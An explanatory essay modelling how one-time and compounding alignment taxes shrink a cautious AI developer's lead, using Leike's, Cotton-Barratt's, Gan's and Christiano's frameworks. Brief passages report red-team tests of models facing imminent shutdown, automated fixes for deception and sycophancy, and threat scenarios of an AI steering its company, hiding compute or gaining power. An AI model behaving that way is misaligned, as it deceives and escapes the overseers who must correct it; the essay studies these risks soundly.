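# One-time and compounding alignment taxes, and how long a cautious AI developer can keep its lead

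## What an alignment tax is and what a capability lead is

An alignment tax, which some researchers call a safety tax, is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make an AI system do what people intend, compared with an equally advanced system whose developer skipped that work. It matters most when developers compete. For example, a cautious developer with a six-month lead might lose it by spending money and time on making its models safe while its rival spends nothing. Six months is a realistic lead, since Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That figure does not account for what either side spends on safety.

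Whether a cautious developer keeps its lead depends on how safety work slows it down. If the work delays it once by two months, a six-month lead shrinks to four. If the work makes all its later progress a little slower, the rival gains on it every month and, given enough time, overtakes it. The developer that starts ahead and does the safety work is a *restrained leader*, and the one that starts behind and skips it is an *unrestrained latecomer*. The same terms apply to AI systems when one system accepts limits and another does not.

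### Where the term comes from

The earliest use of *alignment tax* listed in Wiktionary is from a talk that Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who was among the first to work on the dangers of advanced AI, but the talk made the phrase popular.

The published version of *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) separates alignment from competence. An aligned system is trying to do what its operator wants, but it may do it badly. The alignment tax is the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". It can range from zero, where nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to 100%, where the aligned system would be useless. Christiano describes two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can find the will to accept it, or researchers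 can reduce it, either by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by finding aligned versions of the algorithms that developers already use.

### How developers build a model

Most arguments about the tax concern language models, which developers train in stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and picks up much of its knowledge and skill in the process. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to change how it behaves, and much safety training takes this form.

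One widely used method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare answers from the model and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which anyone can compare models. *Compute* is the amount of calculation a computer does. *Inference compute* is the compute a finished model uses when it runs, as distinct from the compute used to train it. More inference compute often produces better answers, because the model can reason at greater length or make several attempts and keep the best. *Effective compute* counts better methods along with hardware. If a new training technique achieves with one chip what used to take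 ten, the developer's effective compute has risen tenfold with the same number of chips.

### Leike's three kinds of tax

Jan Leike split the alignment tax into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written around the time of ChatGPT's launch. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI, and most of his examples come from there.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, a variant of its GPT-3 model that it fine-tuned to follow instructions, scores fell on some benchmarks for question answering and translation. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning won back most of the loss, though not all of it. Leike would rather express such a loss in inference compute, because compute has a price. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one just to match the unaligned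 model, it needs twice the compute, and the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. (Counted in the same way as the first case it comes to 30%, since only three of the four answers are extra.)

A development tax is the money and labour spent on alignment, including RLHF software, people to rate answers, researchers and compute. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost between 5 and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He also thought that most of this cost did not depend on the model's size, so a model ten times larger would have needed about the same effort. If that held in general, it would be very good news for a cautious leader, but Leike was guessing about models far weaker than today's.

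The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it. OpenAI's RLHF process ran from collecting prompts and sample answers to a final round of human evaluation, and most steps needed some debugging. The whole process took about nine months for GPT-3. Later, OpenAI could reuse code and data to produce a fairly good model within three months. Leike doubted that the wait would keep shrinking to almost nothing. He argued that once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will need other methods, such as AI-assisted evaluation, and that refining the old process will not shorten the wait for those models.

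Which kind of tax does the most harm depends on the setting. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. He pointed to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that also hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and found more users, although he conceded that the products also differed in other ways. AI systems that do alignment research have no customers to lose, so a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times might be tolerable for them, but a delay could still be serious.

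### The comparison behind the number

Recent technical papers often use "alignment tax" to mean only the loss of performance, measured on a single model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which deals with models that write out their reasoning before they answer, counts only a drop in reasoning ability, so the tax is zero if reasoning holds steady or improves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also includes the complexity of implementing a method, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is simple to implement and reduces performance little.

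The size of an alignment tax depends a great deal on which model is the baseline. Leike reports that people on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to the GPT-3 base model with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Compared with a raw base model, alignment made the product more useful, which is a *negative tax*. But a rival that skips safety would fine-tune its model for usefulness rather than sell a raw base model, and would leave out the refusals and the long testing. Compared with that rival, the cautious developer may still bear a tax. Leike noted that the preference figures leave out content restrictions and other safety measures.

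An alignment tax also has no definite size until someone specifies how safe the system has to be. Training a model to refuse 99 out of 100 dangerous requests may barely reduce its capability, while getting to 9,999 out of 10,000 may reduce it a lot, so two developers who report different taxes may have reached different levels of safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with this by fixing a *safety level* in advance, which consists of a stated test and a tolerated failure rate on it. The tax is the capability the model loses in reaching that level. Developers can measure this loss on a fixed set of benchmarks or convert it into the equivalent amount of training compute. Few of the tax figures in circulation are defined this carefully.

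### Measuring a lead in months

A *lead* is the number of months the follower, at its own unrestrained pace, needs to reach the capability the leader has today. Nobody can observe this number directly because it depends on future progress, so people who track AI progress compare past releases instead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) does this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It measures the time between a new open model's release and the release of the first proprietary model to score at least as high on a broad index of capability. By this measure, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 in June 2026, with a score of 51.

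The best proprietary model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months measures how much earlier a leader had reached the 51 that Z.ai scored in June, not how long Z.ai would need to get from 51 to 60. The two periods are equal if both sides advance at the same steady rate. If the follower advances faster, the real lead is shorter than 3.4 months.

Measuring a lead in months avoids some of the problems with comparing benchmark scores. A point on one benchmark has no fixed relation to a point on another. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by eight points since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a furniture assembly test on which scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If scores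 rose evenly, a ten-point gap would equal about two months on that test, compared with five months on the index. Percentage scores also stop at 100, so two models can tie on an easy test even if one is far more capable. Many safety measures also cause delays, which are already measured in months, so a developer can compare a three-month testing delay directly with a six-month lead.

Measuring a lead in months has weaknesses. The lag differs by subject. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on the furniture test in September 2026 and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October, according to Epoch AI, compared with four months on the general index in May. Trackers mostly use release dates, so they understate the lead of a developer that keeps its best model in-house. A six-month lead also represents a larger gap in capability when the whole field is advancing faster.

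### A late start and a slower pace

Suppose two people walk the same road at the same speed, and one stops to tie a shoelace. She falls fifty metres behind where she would have been, and an hour later she is still fifty metres behind. If she instead puts on a heavy pack that slows her slightly, she loses almost nothing in the first minute, but the loss keeps growing, and anyone behind her without a pack will eventually pass her.

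A *one-time penalty* lowers capability by a fixed proportion, or delays it by a fixed time, without changing the later rate of growth. A *growth penalty* lowers the rate itself. A large one-time penalty can do less harm than a small growth penalty if the race lasts long enough.

Leike's three kinds do not each fit into just one of these two. A delay, for example, can be either. Suppose every new model has to wait three months for safety tests. If the researchers start on the next model during the tests, each release comes three months late, but the delay never grows. If they have to wait for the results before starting, every generation adds another three months, and the developer has a growth penalty even though no single delay looks alarming.

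A loss of performance can also be either one-time or compounding. If a chatbot is slightly worse at translation, its developer loses some customers, but the next model is unaffected. But AI models now help to build their successors, in what one may call a *research loop*, so a weaker model can slow research and lead to a weaker successor. Leike considered a case in which AI systems do a fixed amount of alignment work for each new generation. If that work would cost 1% of the new model's development budget without any tax, even a 1,000% tax would raise it only to 11%, which a rich company could afford. He added that the performance tax on the new generation must not be much higher than on the present one, or the taxes will compound from one generation to the next.

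Researchers disagree about which of these pictures fits AI. Some think a developer bears the alignment tax once, or that the tax peaks and then falls as safety methods mature. Others expect every more capable generation to need new safety work, so that the tax accumulates. *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes the premise that there must be a tax at all, and argues that the old forecast of a significant one looks less and less likely. Much of the dispute is about whether the techniques that work on present models will work on larger ones, and whether safety measures slow down the people and AI systems building the next model. How long the leader has to stay ahead also matters, and can decide the case even for someone who accepts that the tax accumulates, because a leader that needs its lead for one more year can tolerate a slowdown that would be ruinous over ten.

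## How a one-time penalty and a growth penalty change a lead

To illustrate how much the two kinds of penalty differ, suppose that capability doubles every four months and the leader starts six months ahead. Assume also that only the leader takes on a safety penalty, and that the rival neither copies the leader nor changes its own pace.

Data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, give some support to the assumption of steady doubling. METR times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fits these task lengths much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The doubling time is less certain. METR (2026) put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated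 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months.

Let *g* be the monthly increase in the natural logarithm of capability. Doubling every four months makes *g* equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. If the leader's log capability starts at zero, it reaches *gt* after *t* months. The rival is *T* months behind, so its log capability is *g*(*t* − *T*). A six-month lead is one and a half doublings, so the leader begins 2.8 times as capable as its rival.

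### A loss that happens once

Suppose safety training removes a share τ of the leader's capability, after which the leader grows at its old rate. Multiplying capability by 1 − τ adds ln(1 − τ), a negative number, to its logarithm. The leader gains *g* every month, so the time it needs to get back to where it was is

−ln(1 − τ)/*g* months.

A one-time penalty shortens the lead only once. If capability doubles every four months, a 10% loss of capability sets the leader back 0.105/0.173, or about 0.6 months, which cuts the lead from 6 months to 5.4. Ten years later the lead is still 5.4 months. Losing half its capability sets the leader back one doubling, or four months, and a single safety measure would have to remove about 65% of capability to erase the lead. The same loss sets the leader back further when the field is moving more slowly. If capability doubles every seven months, a 10% loss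 sets the leader back 1.1 months, and a 45% loss erases the lead.

The percentage must refer to a scale on which capability doubles at a steady rate, such as METR's task lengths, so the formula does not apply to a 10% drop in an exam-style benchmark score.

### A slower rate of growth

Now suppose that safety work lowers the leader's growth rate by a share θ, from *g* to (1 − θ)*g*. After *t* months the leader's log capability is (1 − θ)*gt*. The rival reaches that level in month *T* + (1 − θ)*t*. The lead at month *t* is the time still to go until then:

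*T* + (1 − θ)*t* − *t* = *T* − θ*t*.

The leader therefore loses θ months of its lead every month, and the rival catches up after *T*/θ months. The growth rate *g* cancels out, so the result is the same whether capability doubles every four months or every seven. If the lead is six months, the rival catches up after 20 months with a 30% growth penalty, 60 months with a 10% penalty, and 600 months (50 years) with a 1% penalty.

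Over the first half-year, a 10% growth penalty shortens the lead by roughly 0.6 months, about as much as a one-time loss of 10% of the leader's capability, so the two are hard to distinguish from early results. For the first 40 months, a one-time loss of half the leader's capability shortens the lead more than the 10% growth penalty does.

A slowed leader can look further ahead than it is, because trackers compare past releases. Under a steady growth penalty of θ, the lag they show soon becomes 1/(1 − θ) times the true lead. After a year at a 30% penalty, a tracker would show a lag of 3.4 months when the true lead is only 2.4. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI race between two countries, distinguishes the two measures as "calendar lag" and "catch-up time".

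### Losses that the next model inherits

Many safety penalties recur with every new model. If a developer releases a model every six months and safety training makes each one 10% less capable, the effect on the lead depends on whether the loss carries over to the next model.

If the developer trains each new model from scratch, using data and methods that the last round of safety training did not affect, the tenth model, like the first, is 10% weaker than it would otherwise have been. The lead stays at 5.4 months. This is a one-time penalty, even though it applies to every release.

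If the weakened model helps to build its successor and the whole shortfall carries over, the second model is 19% weaker than it would have been and the tenth is 65% weaker. By then, after about five years, the lead has gone. Over six months, log capability would normally rise by 1.04, and each fresh loss takes away 0.105, so growth falls by about 10%. In general, a loss τ that recurs every *P* months and carries over in full is equivalent to a growth penalty of

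θ = −ln(1 − τ)/(*gP*).

A 10% loss gives a growth penalty of almost exactly 10% here by coincidence. With a seven-month doubling time, a 10% loss in every six-month generation gives a growth penalty of 18%, and the lead lasts less than three years. With a four-month doubling time and a new model every three months, the growth penalty is 20%.

The next model may also inherit only part of the loss. If half of each shortfall carries over, the total delay is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 and so on, which never exceeds 1.2 months. If 90% carries over, the delay approaches 6.1 months, slightly more than the entire lead, but after ten generations the leader has lost only four months. The delay grows without limit only if the loss carries over in full, the extreme case of the compounding that Leike warned of in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

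If a developer dropped a safety measure today and its next model were as capable as if the measure had never existed, the measure's penalty would be one-time. If the next model were still weaker, some of the loss would have carried over.

### Delays in every cycle

Repeated delays also act as a growth penalty. Suppose a developer stops all development for a month of safety tests after every six months of progress. Six months of progress then takes seven months, so the growth penalty is 1/7, or about 14%, and a six-month lead ends after 42 months. With a two-month stop, the penalty is 1/4 and the lead ends after 24 months.

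This calculation assumes that nothing useful happens during the wait. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before they use it in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their simulation, a 60-day wait for each new model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, only about twice the length of a single wait. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has committed to delayed it by 37 days. The totals are small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

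### Penalties that change over time

If the growth penalty varies, the lost lead in months is the sum of the monthly penalties (or the integral of θ over time, if the penalty changes continuously). A 50% penalty for six months and a complete halt for three months each shorten the lead by three months. A leader that started six months ahead keeps the remaining three months if it then returns to full speed.

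Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, account for capability in the same way in a game between two AI firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and its capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds. A firm that runs at speed *a* therefore has a growth penalty of 1 − *a*.

A penalty that lasts forever can still cause a limited loss if it shrinks quickly enough. If it starts at 30% and halves every six months, the total loss never exceeds 2.6 months, so the leader stays ahead. If it halves only every 18 months, the total loss approaches 7.8 months, and the rival draws level after about 38 months.

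Which penalty is worse also depends on how much time has passed. A leader that loses half its capability once is worse off after one year than a leader with a 30% growth penalty, but better off after two years.

| Cost to the leader | Lead after 12 months | Lead after 24 months | Rival draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time loss of 10% | 5.4 months | 5.4 months | Never |
| One-time loss of 50% | 2.0 months | 2.0 months | Never |
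| 50% growth penalty for the first six months only | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | Never |
| 10% growth penalty | 4.8 months | 3.6 months | Month 60 |
| One-month halt after every six months of work | 5.0 months | 3.0 months | Month 42 |
| 30% growth penalty | 2.4 months | 1.2 months behind | Month 20 |

### A race with a finish line

A leader does not need to stay ahead forever if what counts is who first reaches some particular level of capability. Suppose that level is *R* months of untaxed work away for the leader. With a growth penalty of θ, the leader arrives after *R*/(1 − θ) months. The rival has to cover its six-month deficit as well, so it arrives after *T* + *R* months. The leader gets there first if *R*/(1 − θ) is less than *T* + *R*, which rearranges to

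θ < *T*/(*T* + *R*).

For a six-month lead and a goal 18 months away, the limit is 6/24, or 25%, at which both developers arrive in month 24. At 10%, the leader arrives in month 20, four months before its rival, and at 30% it arrives almost two months after its rival. In Gan's model, a leader too slow to stay ahead indefinitely can also win if it reaches the final milestone before the follower passes it.

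The further away the goal is, the smaller the growth penalty the leader can tolerate. The limit is 50% for a goal six months away, 14% for one three years away and 9% for one five years away. A leader that thinks it has 18 months to go and accepts a 20% penalty will lose if the goal is actually three years away. A one-time penalty lowers the limit further. If safety training also sets the leader back by *d* months, it has *R* + *d* months of work to do at the slower pace, and the limit becomes (*T* − *d*)/(*T* + *R*). For a goal 18 months away, a two-month setback lowers the limit from 25% to about 17%.

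### When growth is not exponential

The results for growth penalties hold for exponential growth and for any other growth law in which a developer's pace depends only on the capability it already has. Under such a law, all unrestrained developers pass through each capability level at the same speed, so each level can be measured by the months of unrestrained work needed to reach it. On this scale, the rival advances one month per calendar month. The leader progresses at 1 − θ times the unrestrained pace at every level, so it advances only 1 − θ months, and its lead shrinks by θ months per calendar month.

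If unrestrained capability *C* follows d*C*/d*t* = *f*(*C*), the leader's capability follows d*C*/d*t* = (1 − θ)*f*(*C*). For any positive function *f*, the leader moves along the same curve at 1 − θ times the speed.

The delay caused by a one-time loss of capability depends on how capability grows. If capability starts from zero and rises by a fixed amount each month, a 10% loss in month 50 sets a developer back five months, and the same loss in month 100 sets it back ten. If growth speeds up, the same loss causes a shorter delay. METR estimated that benchmark progress at Anthropic had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). A speed-up of that size would cut the delay caused by a 10% loss from about 0.6 months to 0.3.

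The timetable argument fails if the rival can copy the leader, because the rival's pace then depends on how far behind it is. It also fails if some of the growth comes from outside the developer, for instance from a chip supply that grows with calendar time. In Gan's model, research speed depends on both capability and compute, and a developer's compute doubles every six months regardless of what it spends on safety.

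If a leader permanently moves 10% of its research compute into safety, and compute doubles every six months, the compute left for capability research is always 0.9 months behind where it would have been. Under Gan's equation for research speed, the delay in capability approaches 0.9 months and never exceeds it. The shift is therefore a one-time penalty. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) calls a fixed ratio of safety investment to capability investment a "constant safety tax", which sounds like a growth penalty but has this one-time effect when compute grows at a steady rate.

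Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a 10% cut in compute slows research by about 5%. Without outside growth in compute, this would be a true growth penalty of 5%, and it would end a six-month lead after nearly ten years.

The 0.9-month limit protects the lead only if the rival's compute also stays six months behind, because a rival with more chips can close a given gap faster. In Gan's example, both countries pause and the capability gap stays the same, but over two years the time the follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed work falls from 12 months to 5.7.

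### Level effects and growth effects in economics

Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, draws a similar distinction between *growth effects*, which change an economy's long-run rate of growth, and *level effects*, which raise or lower its growth path without changing that rate. His example of a level effect comes from Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, in which technology improves at a rate that nothing inside the economy can alter. If people save more, the economy accumulates more machines, but each additional machine adds less output than the one before. Growth rises for a while, then returns to its old rate, leaving the economy richer than it would have been but growing no faster. Technology in Solow's model plays much the same role as outside growth in compute does in Gan's.

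A level effect can look like a growth effect while it is being phased in. Lucas gives the example of an economy that removes an inefficiency worth 5% of output over ten years. It grows only half a percentage point a year faster, and only for those ten years. AI safety costs could mislead an observer in the same way. If a leader phases in a measure over two years and it eventually costs 10% of capability, the leader grows about 2.5% more slowly during those two years. An observer who extended that trend would expect a six-month lead to disappear after about twenty years, although the measure will never cost more than 0.6 months of the lead.

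In the 1980s, economists began to build models in which growth comes from inside the economy. The simplest are called AK models because output equals a constant, A, times the stock of capital, K. Extra capital never becomes less productive, so a permanent rise in investment raises the growth rate permanently. AK models resemble the case in which each AI model inherits all of its predecessor's losses.

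*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) checked that prediction against history. Jones fitted a straight trend to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The forecast was only about 5% too high. Yet many things that were supposed to raise growth permanently had increased a great deal, including investment in many rich countries and the number of scientists and engineers in research. Jones estimated that a permanent rise in investment lifts growth for only eight to ten years.

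His result did not settle the matter. *A Defense of AK Growth Models* uses data going back to the 19th century and finds a strong positive relationship between investment rates and growth rates, with only brief departures from it. The choice of period evidently affects the result a good deal, even with more than a century of records, and AI developers have only a few years of comparable data.

Even if Jones is right about economies, that would not reassure an AI leader much, because a slowdown that economists consider temporary may last longer than the race. If a 30% growth penalty disappeared completely after eight years, a leader with a six-month head start would have lost its lead before the end of the second year.

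## The view that safety is paid for once, or peaks and then gets cheaper

A growth penalty ends a lead only if it lasts long enough, and some researchers doubt that it will. They think developers could solve most of the alignment problem at some point and then apply the solution with little further slowdown. In a more cautious version, the tax rises while AI systems are overtaking people, peaks, and then falls to a low level. If either version is right, a developer with a big enough lead can stay ahead despite the delay.

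### Fixed costs and a scalable solution

If Leike was right that most of the cost of alignment does not depend on a model's size, that cost becomes a smaller share of the total as models get more expensive. Suppose alignment takes 20% of GPT-3's development cost, the top of his range, and each new model costs ten times as much to develop as the last. The same alignment work would be 2% of the next model's cost and 0.2% of the one after. If each generation takes six months and is delayed by a percentage equal to alignment's share of its cost, the delays over all generations add up to only about 1.3 months.

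Developers may not spend this way. Leike noted in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developers tend to put more alignment effort into larger models, because an expensive model justifies a bigger team. A leader under pressure could go back to the smaller team, but only if that team could still make the larger model safe. Researchers have only begun to measure how the necessary effort changes with model size.

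He also considered an "indefinitely scalable solution", a method that would keep working however capable models became. Finding one would be a one-time cost. All that matters then is whether humanity could raise more than the full cost of the search, including any tax on the AI systems that help with it, before it is too late. If the search would cost $10 billion without a tax and governments and companies could raise $500 billion, even a tax that multiplied the cost by ten would not prevent success. But this condition accounts for time only in the words "before it is too late", and a leader six months ahead cannot always get an answer faster by spending more money.

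Leike, who now works at Anthropic, has since argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that human researchers have a smaller task than aligning superintelligence themselves. They need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust, and their part of the work would end there. He argues that they can check the model's work because alignment research is their own field, and that the model can solve the rest of the problem if people could have.

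Leike has some evidence that alignment is getting easier. Anthropic has one AI system try to get another to misbehave in invented scenarios, such as an imminent shutdown, while a third judges the result. On this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Much of the improvement came from simple measures. For example, adding some training examples and reinforcement learning prompts cut the rate of one kind of misbehaviour by AI agents to almost zero, where it stayed. This fits the one-time view, which predicts that fixes will keep working in later models, but Leike was writing in January 2026, only four months after that fix first shipped.

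AI can already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to correct ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced all ten significantly and largely preserved the models' general capability. Public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the automated researchers had a score to improve. Failures that nobody can measure yet may take much more work to correct.

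### Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions

Cotton-Barratt generalises the idea of a one-time solution by asking how much safety investment, S, a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability, C. For a *once-and-done problem*, S stops rising once someone finds the solution. His example is the error-correcting code, which adds extra data to a message so that the receiver can fix transmission errors. For an *ongoing problem*, S keeps rising as C increases. Computer security is an example, because advances in the underlying technology create new ways to attack systems.

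Most problems involve both one-time and ongoing burdens. Error-correcting codes make every message slightly less efficient to send, and many individual security flaws have clean fixes even though new flaws keep turning up. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects that somebody will typically solve a large problem, leaving a smaller burden that never goes away.

He suggests measuring C and S by the work needed to reach them, so that both have the same unit and the safety tax is the ratio of S to C. This also makes it easy to work out the effect on a lead. Suppose a developer's resources stay constant, and count both kinds of work in months of its full effort. It reaches capability C after C + S(C) months. A rival that starts *T* months behind and skips safety gets there after *T* + C months. The lead is therefore

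*T* − S(C),

or the original lead minus all the safety work needed so far.

With a six-month lead, a once-and-done problem that takes two months to solve leaves the leader four months ahead for good. An ongoing problem that needs one month of safety work for every five months of capability work ends the lead after 36 months. If the leader needs two months of work for the main solution and then one month for every 50 months of capability work, the rival draws level after about 17 years. (If resources grow steadily instead, a constant ratio causes only a one-time delay.)

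Cotton-Barratt himself was interested in how hard it would be to get everyone to invest enough. He lists four things that affect this, roughly in order of importance:

- the height of the peak, since a tax that never exceeds 0.1% would be fairly easy to coordinate on, while safety spending of a thousand times capability spending would need very serious coordination;
- its suddenness, since after a jump in capability almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while;
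- its length, since people may accept a large cost more readily if it is a one-off;
- the long-run level, since competition eventually has time to wear away any expensive commitment.

The order of importance is different for a leader trying to stay ahead. A short, steep peak and a long, shallow one use up the same amount of lead if they require the same total work, however suddenly that work arises. In a race without a finish line, the long-run level of the tax matters most, because the other sources of delay end. A falling tax doesn't recover time already lost. If S levels off at four months, the tax falls from 40% when C is 10 months to 4% when C is 100 months, but in both cases the leader is four months behind where it would have been without the safety work.

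Cotton-Barratt has a general reason to expect a peak. A weak technology needs little safety work. By the time it is mature, researchers have already discovered everything important about making it capable and safe, so only the running costs of safety remain. In between, developers have to pay for both safety research and the safety measures themselves. He allows that there could be several peaks, or none above the long-run level if researchers finish the work on safety before the work on efficiency.

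Each curve assumes a fixed tolerance for risk, and a lower tolerance gives a higher curve. When engineers understand a problem well, the curves are close together, because being safer mostly means adding spare capacity. For AI, where nobody knows how hard the problem is, Cotton-Barratt expects them to be far apart. A leader might plan three months of safety work based on one estimate, then find that it needs a year based on another.

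### Why the tax on AI might peak and then fall

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, guesses that the safety tax will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks that systems only about as good as people at research and planning have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent base of power, and a secret AI laboratory would need more compute than they could easily hide. A system that tried to steer a leading company from within would face staff who were watching for this and who controlled the hardware.

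He expects strong superintelligence to take less effort to make safe, because he thinks there must be some way to build a mind that does a lot of useful, safe thinking. The first designs may need heavy oversight, but later research should find designs that are safe by construction and need little checking. Moderately superintelligent systems would also have worked out much of the general theory by then. A new kind of AI could make the specific methods obsolete, though he thinks some broader lessons would still apply.

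The middle period is the most dangerous partly because AI may automate research unevenly. The tax rises if AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, and falls if the reverse happens. Cotton-Barratt suspects that AI will automate capability research first because success is easier to score. Safety research may also need a kind of philosophical judgement that AI systems acquire later. Automation could favour safety instead, but he points out that the period would still be risky as long as the opposite remained possible.

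Will Aldred, a commenter, doubted that the judgement would arrive in time. He put the chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at perhaps 30 or 40%, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was relying on a weaker skill, which is reasoning well about questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test. Developers could train for it on toy problems whose answers they knew. If that training fails, safety research could keep trailing capability research, and the tax might not fall when Cotton-Barratt expects. He says he is not very confident in the overall picture and offers it mainly to start a discussion.

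### How much of a lead a peak uses up

Suppose the growth penalty rises evenly from zero to 60% over six months and falls back to zero over the next six. The penalty averages 30% over the year, so the leader loses 3.6 months of its lead. If it started six months ahead, it still has 2.4 months left, and a long-run penalty of 2% would take another ten years to use that up. If the penalty reaches the same peak but takes two years to rise and fall, the leader loses 7.2 months and the rival gets ahead.

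How much lead a developer can use for safety work depends partly on politics. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a case in which a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for this work. Most leads in that range would cover the one-year peak, but only those near the top would cover the two-year peak. If the US government secured one to three years of lead time, that would cover either peak. With strong international cooperation, Greenblatt imagines a lead of ten years.

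A leader could also deal with the peak by pausing. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a constant speed, slower than AI development at full speed. Under one strategy, the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Suppose it pauses two months' work above the threshold. If safety advances at half speed, the pause lasts four months and a six-month lead falls to two. If safety advances at a quarter speed, the pause would need to last eight months, but the rival catches up after six. The threshold also keeps moving, so a leader that stayed level with it after the pause could advance only as fast as safety research. This is an ongoing problem in Cotton-Barratt's sense, which a pause does not solve.

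The peak might not shorten the developer's lead if the extra safety compute comes from somewhere other than capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The model covers the 18 months from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts. When the extra safety compute is taken from customer service, every new capability still arrives on its original date. If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received over those months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario. In the rules that Gan tested, also slowing capability research would lower the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

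The probabilities are only illustrative because they rest on judgements about risk, but the idea of taking compute for safety from customers instead of research matters a good deal for a leader that fears a rival. Its main weakness is that compute in the model grows at the same rate regardless of sales. A real developer that turned customers away would have less money for chips, which might leave less compute for research after all. There may also be less compute to take from customers than in Gan's baseline. In one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers.

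### The strategy-stealing assumption

A related argument concerns the much longer contest over who shapes the distant future. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers what happens if, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people of similar size has an analogous one that wins them a similar amount of *flexible influence*. This means resources and power that are useful for many goals, which people need because they do not yet know everything they will want.

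Suppose people and their aligned AI systems hold 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI holds 1%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI, and every group could copy its strategy. On average, each group would do as well as the unaligned AI, so people should keep about 99% of the resources. They might do better by working together, for instance to shut down the unaligned systems.

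This works only if both sides' resources grow at the same rate. If aligned systems have a growth penalty of θ, then after the rival's resources have doubled *n* times, people's advantage has shrunk from 99 to 1 to

99 × 2^(−θ*n*) to 1.

With no growth penalty, the ratio of people's resources to the other side's stays at 99 to 1. If people lost half their resources once, the ratio would fall to 49.5 to 1, and they would keep 98% of the total from then on. With a 10% growth penalty, the two sides are level after about 66 doublings, and people have only 1% after another 66. A smaller penalty only delays this. People's share would stop falling if growth stopped. If that happened after 20 doublings at a 10% penalty, for example, people would still hold 96%.

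Even a one-time loss is harder to bear with a smaller head start. With a six-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the leader has 74% of the two developers' combined capability. A one-time loss of half its capability lowers its share to 59%.

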